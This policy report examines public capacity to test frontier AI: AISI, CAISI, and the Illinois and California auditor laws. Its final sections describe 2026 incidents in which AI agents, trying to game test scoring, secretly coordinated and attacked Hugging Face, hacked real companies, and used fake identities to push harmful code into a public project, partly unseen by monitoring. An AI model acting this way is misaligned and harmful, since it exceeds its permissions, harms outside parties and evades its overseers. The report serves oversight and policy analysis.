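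Ministers have considered giving AISI legal powers for years. In the 2024 King's Speech, the government promised a stronger role for the institute and binding requirements for the few companies that build the most powerful models. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister made no commitment and replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Lloyd (2025, *AI Security Institute*) gave the House of Lords much the same answer that October.

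The summer's security incidents made the government more open to compulsory testing. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the government would consider requiring tests before release if it seemed useful, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. At the end of November, however, the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

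A legal power to demand access would prevent a company from refusing simply because testing was inconvenient. It would be less useful in a case like September's, where Anthropic would have had to choose between a British order and a request from its own government. Britain could threaten to keep the model off its market, but that would matter little to a company offering the model only to Americans.

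Forcing laboratories to give access could also make them less open. AISI says its collaboration with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop models, and a company might share less with a body that could later fine it. This concern is reasonable but not decisive, because the government could leave AISI as a research institute and give another body the power to demand access. That body would then ask AISI to do the testing. The laboratories would know that a bad result could have consequences, but also that they couldn't avoid the test by ending their relationship with AISI.

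AISI's informal position also makes it harder for Parliament to supervise. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete on 7 September to press for a meeting it had first requested in July.

### Staff who may go back to the laboratories

AISI hires from AI companies, and many of its employees could return to one for about twice the pay. That prospect could make an evaluator lenient, but she might equally decide that the best way to impress Anthropic is to find a flaw its engineers missed.

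There is good evidence on this question from financial regulation. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rules for US financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. The study compared how tough the cases were, using measures such as the share of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether the chief executive was a defendant, and whether criminal proceedings followed.

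SEC lawyers who later joined law firms that defend clients against the agency had, on average, brought tougher cases than their colleagues, the opposite of what we would expect if they had gone easy on companies to please future employers. The likely explanation is that defence firms want skilled lawyers, and lawyers show their skill by winning. The researchers found some signs of leniency in particular groups, including lawyers based in Washington. Careers were also not assigned at random, so the most ambitious lawyers may simply have been both tougher in court and more likely to leave.

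Part of this finding should carry over to AISI. AISI shares its findings with laboratories, so they see its evaluators' work directly, and they have strong reasons to hire people who are good at breaking models. But an SEC lawyer could choose among many law firms, none of which she was suing, while an AISI evaluator tests the models of the handful of frontier laboratories that might hire her. If she antagonized one, she would lose a large share of her possible future employers.

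AISI's evaluators also face a pressure that the SEC's lawyers didn't, because the institute could lose access to the next model if it publishes a hostile report. This hasn't stopped it from publishing unflattering results about every major laboratory, but it might still affect smaller choices, such as how bluntly to word a conclusion.

The main formal protection is the civil service's Business Appointment Rules. Senior officials, and in some circumstances more junior ones, need permission to take certain outside jobs for a period after they leave. The department can impose a waiting period or forbid them to lobby their old colleagues. The restrictions are likely to be light for most evaluators. Stricter ones might do more harm than good, because researchers might not join AISI if they had to spend a year out of work after leaving.

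MPs have begun to question the rules on moves between senior public roles and major technology companies. After Matt Clifford, who had helped set up AISI, resigned as chair of the government research agency ARIA, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee, Liam Byrne, asked the government to publish its assessments and advice on the case and to say whether it would review the rules. Publishing such decisions would be an easy improvement at AISI too, at least for its directors.

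### Keeping people

AISI doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate, so the evidence on retention is incomplete. It has gained at least two people from the AI Office and lost at least one to it. Its careers page now describes Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director. Leung has stayed and became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

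Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of a September Financial Times report, says several AISI employees have taken sick leave because of stress. The FT's sources blamed the intense schedule of testing unreleased models and worry about the technology. One former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can produce a stressful and sometimes toxic workplace. These accounts come from a few people, and staff at the laboratories described similar strain. But AISI can't easily slow down, because companies decide when their models are ready and often leave evaluators little time before release.

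In 2026 the institute advertised for someone to work on pay and retention, which it called top priorities for its director and chief technology officer (*AISI Pay and Reward Lead*). The work includes reviewing the technical allowance and developing "non-standard reward approaches". The post pays £44,620 and carries no technical allowance.

AISI could afford to pay its engineers more. If 100 technical employees earned an average of £110,000, their salaries, pensions and employer's national insurance would cost about £14 million a year, or just over a fifth of the institute's annual £66 million. Raising each salary by £50,000 through the allowance would add just under £6 million, but an engineer at level 7 would then earn more than the prime minister.

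## The United States: a federal testing centre and state laws that rely on private auditors

The American testing centre, CAISI, is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. Like AISI, it has no power over companies. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to let American authorities test new models before AISI did, CAISI had no permanent director and about a sixth of AISI's money.

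Some states have passed their own laws on frontier models. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire private auditors, and California will decide which auditors are qualified. Under these laws, a state doesn't need to employ a large team of evaluators, but it still needs someone in government who can understand the auditors' reports.

### CAISI's money and staff

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

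Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund to spend over two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* therefore puts its funding at about $15 million a year and AISI's at almost six times that. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) counts only the $10 million, which makes CAISI's budget about an eighth of AISI's.

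Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If AISI has a little over 100 people, CAISI has around 30, though counts of AISI's staff differ too much for a precise figure. CAISI's small team has a good reputation. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making models do what their developers intend).

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI struggles to recruit because the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector. The Department of Homeland Security offered AI specialists $143,000 in 2024, which is close to AISI's mid-scale pay, so the pay gap with the laboratories is probably similar to AISI's.

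Kratsios wants CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", in which they work in government for a limited time before returning to industry. This would keep the centre's knowledge current but also make the revolving door a normal part of its staffing.

Experts can work with CAISI without taking an ordinary federal job. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites them to come as guest researchers, among other routes. A university researcher could presumably help with an evaluation this way while keeping her post.

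CAISI also has agreements with SecureBio and Signature Science for chemical and biological tests. If it used both in full, it would spend $6 million, or 60% of one year's funding from Congress, on a single area of risk, though it may never order that much.

CAISI may get more money. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) names Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the bill's sponsor. He thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, slightly more than AISI gets. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule stopped the committee from going above $20 million.

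The loan already brings CAISI to $15 million for two years, so an increase to $20 million would add less than it appears to. IFP, a think tank, considers $15 million too little for the work the administration expects of the centre in its AI Action Plan. That work includes building evaluations, writing standards and continuously monitoring new models.

### Directors, publication and the White House

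The centre lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His case must worry other candidates, since most people with experience of frontier models have worked for one of a handful of companies, any of which could fall out of favour.

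His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over the centre while continuing to run NIST (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He was still doing both jobs in November.

In June the administration also reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, and Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about the order on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Publication matters a great deal to a body without legal powers, because a company that disliked an unpublished CAISI finding could ignore it without anyone outside the government knowing. AISI's findings on Mythos, by contrast, reached businesses within days.

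The two officials who received the letter, Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were already helping to run the centre. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited them to do so in about April, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites a report by The Information. In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials, about a tenth of a staff of 30, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

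Supporters of the move argue that it could bring the centre more influence and money, and a decision in June gives them some evidence. When the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI had apparently tested one of them only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. Transformer found that the test results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Evaluators who worked near those people might at least be heard.

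Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argued that officials should explain such consequential decisions in public. Their concerns seem justified while CAISI can't publish. A scientist who reports to a political adviser can still give honest advice, but if the adviser rejects it, Congress and the public can't compare the advice with the decision.

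### What CAISI can test

CAISI tests American companies' unreleased models only if the companies agree. It has had testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, but in May 2026 the Department of Commerce removed the details from its website without giving a reason. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that testing was continuing.

The quality of these tests is hard to judge. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI's tests may have been less thorough, but companies choose what goes into these documents, and some of CAISI's results may be secret.

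The centre's published model assessments include two of Chinese models. In 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones and considered the consequences for national security. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, so the centre's engineers didn't need Z.ai's permission to run GLM-5.2 on their own computers, train it further or try to remove its safeguards. They can do these things to an American company's closed model only if the company lets them.

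CAISI's mission may also affect what it looks for. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus: helping the American economy adopt AI, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, making the use of American AI secure, and protecting it from adversaries. The centre's website also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A report that an American model was dangerous would make the first two aims harder to achieve, although an evaluator can promote an industry and still test its products honestly.

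Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre out of the Department of Commerce because that department exists to promote economic growth. They have considered the Department of Energy as one alternative because it has experience of national security work and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The House bill would only commission a study of the question.

### Illinois: an annual audit by a private firm

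Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, with large majorities from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should have passed something similar but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York already had laws based on the same template. All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. Only Illinois also requires developers to pay an auditor to check that they follow it.

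The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Each company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the conditions, whichever is later.

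The company chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must show that it is competent, including that it has employed or contracted people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, though accountants developed most of these for company finances.

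The auditor has a right to see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. This is better access than AISI has, because the company can't simply refuse. But the company can make auditors read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. Under those conditions, auditors could miss an inconsistency between two long documents that they would have spotted if they had copies of both.

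An audit under the Act checks a company's compliance and does not evaluate its models. Suppose a company promises in its framework to delay any model that doubles a novice's success at a harmless stand-in for growing a virus. The auditor has to find out whether the company ran that test and kept its promise, but doesn't have to repeat the test or decide whether doubling was a sensible threshold. The company still chooses which danger to test for, builds the tasks and does the elicitation, and a company with a weak framework could pass every audit.

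### One audit from start to finish

A developer hiring an auditing firm in January 2028, for example, would not need the state government to approve its choice. If the firm had plenty of experience in cybersecurity but none in biology, an official would have to notice this and decide whether the audit still met the Act's standard of competence. The state would first need its own expertise at this point.

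The auditors spend the spring reading records at the company's offices. The framework requires a new biological test whenever further training substantially modifies a model. The auditors find that the company released an updated model in February without one. The company replies that the update was minor. The auditors disagree, and in their report they describe a material deviation from the framework, include the company's explanation, and recommend repeating the test.

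The company receives the report on 1 September. By 1 October it must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each removal.

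In this example, the company redacts two pages about the February training, claiming they are a trade secret. The state can ask to see the report, but the Act lets the company make the same redactions in that copy. The state needs someone who knows enough about training to tell whether those pages would help a competitor or mainly show that the update was large.

The attorney general then decides whether to sue. A critical audit doesn't lead to a penalty by itself, but failing to follow the framework does, so the case would depend on whether the update was substantial. The company's engineers would testify that it wasn't. The attorney general could hire an expert for the trial, but would first need someone to advise on whether the case was worth bringing.

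A court could order the company to pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU can fine a provider up to 3%. Bad publicity from the published report may well worry the company more than the fine.

A favourable report would be harder for the state to act on. If the auditors had accepted that the update was minor, they would report no deviation, and officials would have no obvious reason to investigate. An employee could tell officials about the problem, because the Act protects staff who report violations to the state. Otherwise somebody would have to check a sample of favourable reports against other evidence, such as the company's published test results, and few people outside the industry could do that well.

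Under the Act, the emergency agency also receives summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that companies use internally. It reviews reports of serious safety incidents, which companies must make within 72 hours, and decides whether federal rules are close enough to the Illinois law for a company to follow them instead. The Act doesn't require the agency to hire any technical specialists for this work, and it contains no special rules on pay or recruitment.

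The agency can pay for specialists by charging each large developer a share of the estimated cost of administering the Act. If it hired five at $250,000 a year each, including overheads, and eight companies split the cost equally, each company would pay about $156,000 a year, or around 0.03% of the smallest covered company's revenue. So the main obstacles are likely to be the state's pay scales and its willingness to recruit, not a shortage of public money.

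### California and New York

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for the state to recognise the best-qualified auditors, and AB 1405 requires anyone who sells certain audits to register. Neither law requires a frontier developer to have an audit.

The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations". An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency considers whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that misleads people or fails to maintain its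 standards.

The company still chooses and pays the organisation, at market rates that can't depend on the result. SB 813 gives the organisation no right of access, so the two sides have to agree on it in their contract. A company might volunteer for an audit because, if someone later sues it for harm, a court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant evidence. Each organisation reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but it doesn't have to send them its findings about particular models.

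The agency therefore has to judge methods without seeing how they worked on any one model, which is difficult even for specialists. An earlier version of the bill would have created a fee-funded California AI Standards and Safety Commission to do this and give other state agencies technical expertise. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names the organisation Fathom as the source of that version. Lawmakers dropped the commission and gave the work to an existing agency.

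SB 813 instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is an inexpensive way to get expertise, and engineers from rival companies may point out each other's self-serving suggestions. They are unlikely to do so when the companies all want something, such as easier standards, and an agency without its own experts might not notice that the advice is self-serving.

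AB 1405 regulates auditors' honesty more than their skill. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must avoid any financial, business or employment tie that could reasonably impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate an auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. The digest doesn't mention any test of competence.

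An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must large developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
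| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer | The developer | Whoever commissions the audit |
| Who checks the auditor's competence? | Nobody in advance | The state, before it recognises the auditor | The state registers auditors |
| Who receives the findings? | The developer; the state and public get a redacted copy | The developer; the state gets a yearly report on methods | The audited company |

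An Illinois company could choose an auditor that California had recognised, which would give Illinois some assurance of the auditor's competence at no cost. But California's deadline for its criteria is the day the Illinois audits begin, and the register opens a year later. Companies will probably have to choose their first auditors before California has recognised many, if any.

New York's RAISE Act gives more of the work to the government. It sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and doesn't require an outside audit. As in Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Wilson Sonsini. New York's officials will have the companies' own documents but no auditor's report, so they will need more technical skill than officials in Illinois to check those documents. The state will have to compete with the laboratories for people with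 that skill.

### The argument over private auditors

The main argument for private audits, as for the EU's contractors, is that private firms can afford to pay specialists. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* doubts that governments can hire them at all. The audited companies also pay for the audits, so taxpayers don't have to.

The idea has supporters in both parties. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee private verification organisations. Transformer reports that CAISI would do the licensing, and that large developers would have to hire one of these auditors but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme (DLA Piper, 2026).

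The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have promoted outside evaluation of their companies' safety practices. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, told the Associated Press that this leaves the role of government testing unclear. The Associated Press also notes that a company can restrict such evaluators' access or stop using them. The Illinois law partly fixes this problem by requiring developers to have an auditor and show it the necessary material.

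It doesn't stop the developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year, so auditors still have a reason to be lenient even though the developer can't pay for a particular result. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but a contract to test the same company's models might not. AB 1405 is stricter because it also covers business relationships.

Investigators can depend on a company even when it pays them nothing. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator McNerney's office, reports that METR's inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The credits paid for the use of a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, and the inquiry might have been impossible without the credits. But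 if an auditor can't afford to examine a company's model without the company's help, the company can restrict the examination by giving less help.

The supply of auditors is another concern. The 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build up the expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The law may require only a few auditors. If it covered eight companies and each audit took five specialists three months, the work would occupy the equivalent of ten full-time specialists. Finding ten who know frontier models and have no ties to the company they audit will be difficult, especially as AISI, CAISI, the EU's contractors and the laboratories all want to hire them.

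Auditors also lack agreed standards for parts of the job. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that earlier tests of AI agents looked only at the final result. If an agent had to book a flight, for example, testers checked whether it had made the right booking and could miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Two auditors could approve a company's agent tests in good faith while having very different ideas of what a proper test involves.

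The lack of standards matters less for an Illinois audit than it would for an evaluation, because the auditor checks whether the company has kept its own written promises. But it becomes a serious problem if people treat a favourable audit as proof that a model is safe.

Auditors' dependence on the companies they audit is probably the most serious of these weaknesses, and also the easiest to reduce. Illinois already collects money from developers to run the Act. It could collect the audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself. Researchers have tried this method with other kinds of auditor in a field experiment. The auditors could still earn private salaries at the companies' expense, but the state would need people who could choose suitable auditors and judge their work.

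On 29 September 2026 the White House announced a voluntary accord with leading AI companies that also calls for outside auditors. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether the companies comply.

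## The AI agent incidents of summer 2026: who was able to investigate

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside organisations' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Agents that AISI was testing also took action against outsiders. The developers and testers did not intend any of this. They held most of the records that could explain it, so anyone else needed an invitation or a legal power to investigate.

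### How OpenAI traced an attack to its own agents

The most serious case was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test in early July. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined the attack, which lasted until 13 July. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat the test's automatic scoring.

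OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after its agents overloaded an internal service. The leaders handling that incident didn't know about the message board or what it meant, so they fixed the faults they had found and let the tests resume.

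Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was among those affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The next day its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that both companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

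OpenAI employs far more engineers than any public office that tests models, but it took about nine days to recognise that the attack was its own. It had too little monitoring, and too little communication between the team that saw the message board and the people who could have stopped the tests. A regulator with a hundred more staff would also have known nothing about the attack until Hugging Face reported it.

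Hugging Face also had difficulty analysing the attack. Tom's Hardware reports that two Anthropic models refused to analyse its logs because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model that CAISI has assessed. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem with OpenAI's safety filters, which OpenAI switched off for them. A public investigator would need to arrange such an exemption with a laboratory in advance, or have enough computing power to run an open-weight model.

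### What METR and Redwood Research could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to study how its agents had behaved, and they reached an agreement on 29 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood. METR took no fee, as is its usual policy, but accepted free computing credits from OpenAI.

The original plan was for the three investigators to spend two days in OpenAI's offices. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording everything an agent did and its written reasoning. OpenAI later added about 200 more, and supplied a full copy of the message board late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from this material.

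OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 August and again on 15 August, and their visits totalled six days. After the second visit, they estimated that their transcripts covered a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI did its own check and put the share at roughly 30%. The investigators received a nearly complete set, about 1,300 transcripts, only on the third visit. If the investigation had ended on schedule, its findings would have been based on less than a third of the evidence.

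The three investigators couldn't read all the transcripts in six days. If each had read for 12 hours a day, they would have had about ten minutes for each transcript, and many were millions of words long. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the agents lying, but they couldn't rule it out.

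Even a team as large as AISI's technical staff, about a hundred people, would have had 13 transcripts per person, far too much to read in six days. Any public body that investigates an incident of this size will have to rely on AI tools, and it will need staff who have used them enough to know when to distrust them.

OpenAI also limited the scope of the inquiry. The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to hide their actions. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. A regulator deciding what to require of the company would want answers to the excluded questions.

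OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The investigators couldn't run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had no direct access to the company's systems and had to take its word that nobody had redacted the transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR believes that a thorough investigation requires complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run the models. In this case, it had nearly complete transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but it couldn't search the training data or run the models.

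Even so, the outside investigators offered a different account of the agents' motives. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as focused on obtaining solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the scoring worked. If so, hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't prevent a repeat. The evidence for this conclusion isn't strong, though. An AI tool classified the motives of 100 agents, labelling about 60 as mainly interested in the scoring and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

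The investigators also say they felt pressure because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their choices in drafting the report and negotiating the redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

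METR and Redwood published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report and 36 days after the company's first disclosure. That is fast for such a complicated inquiry, but it still left gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out the same day that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some things.

### One testing firm and four laboratories

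The other companies' incidents all involved Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that tests models' hacking ability in simulated networks before release. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a $450 million valuation, and that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* adds that the firm's website lists Google as a customer.

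OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own test records. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into real companies three times. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed until that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that had given the models internet access.

On 4 August, OpenAI reported a separate case from one of Irregular's tests. On 5 August, Meta acknowledged that one of its models had breached a company. All three laboratories pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular replied that this had not been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", meaning that the models hadn't broken out of a sealed test environment.

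Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed the report on 18 September. It argued that it hadn't needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked and the model had stopped by itself each time, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular said it had told all the affected laboratories in late July.

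Google did tell some people privately about the hacks. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said the company had made sure the three organisations knew, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that a spokesperson said Google had also notified unnamed authorities.

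In August, Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which traces the problem to a single test scenario. Its engineers had made up a company name that matched a real web address, and they missed the match because of "human oversight". The test allowed internet access, so a few models mistook the real site for part of the exercise. Irregular says it has switched off the scenario, is expanding its manual checks and will publish a white paper on safer testing. Its audit was still under way.

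Security specialists criticized Irregular's postmortem. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that an outside reader couldn't test any of the firm's claims. The post didn't give the total number of incidents and gave a detailed account of only one of the three that Anthropic had described. Justin Elze of TrustedSec, a security consultancy, said the firm should have solved the problem of monitoring such tests before selling them.

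The criticism is mostly fair, but the monitoring is difficult. According to Irregular, models went astray in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of hostile activity that the tester asked for, which makes a real attack harder to spot. If only one of 10,000 logs contained a real attack, AI Office staff who checked 100 at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. Random checks are therefore unlikely to catch a rare accident, though they are a good way to judge the quality of a contractor's tests.

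One supplier's mistake affected four competing laboratories, and none of them noticed for weeks or months. The EU faces a similar risk because it has hired contractors to test for cyberattacks and to build a shared system for testing agents. Its contracts should specify who decides on internet access and who watches the tests while they run. A contractor that depends on a few large clients has little reason to publicise its mistakes, so the contracts should also require it to report any accident to the office within a day or so.

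Rushed testing is another risk. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release. A regulator that ordered urgent tests would put its contractors under the same pressure. It could reduce the risk by paying for a check of the test set-up before any emergency, when the engineers have time to find out whether a company invented for a test actually exists.

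### AISI's own tests

AISI had its incident in the same month, while comparing two simulated networks using seven models in 122 test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet, in ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

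Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, and in one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. We can infer little from these rates about how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because AISI had switched off some safeguards, deliberately allowed internet access and, in some runs, misconfigured the task so that it appeared to the agent to have no permitted solution.

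AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then examined all 122 runs using automated searches and expert reading. In August, AISI published a technical report (35 pages, according to Pinsent Masons) that named the models and gave the number of actions.

Of the organisations that quickly published accounts of the summer's incidents in their own tests, AISI gave the most complete one. The Record compares it favourably with Irregular's post. AISI could write it because it had the engineers, computing systems and transcripts, and because no company could limit what it examined.

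AISI was partly to blame. Its staff had begun allowing open internet access when models were weaker, and they didn't reconsider that choice quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm up to three days after the first unauthorised action. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

A public body that runs its own tests can therefore hurt the people it works for, such as the software maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a government experiment. When a laboratory's test goes wrong, AISI can offer an outside opinion, but in this case it had to begin by investigating itself. It plans to have METR review the incident independently and was still settling the scope in August. METR would then have examined both the largest laboratory incident of the summer and the main government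 one.

### What public authorities did, and what held them up

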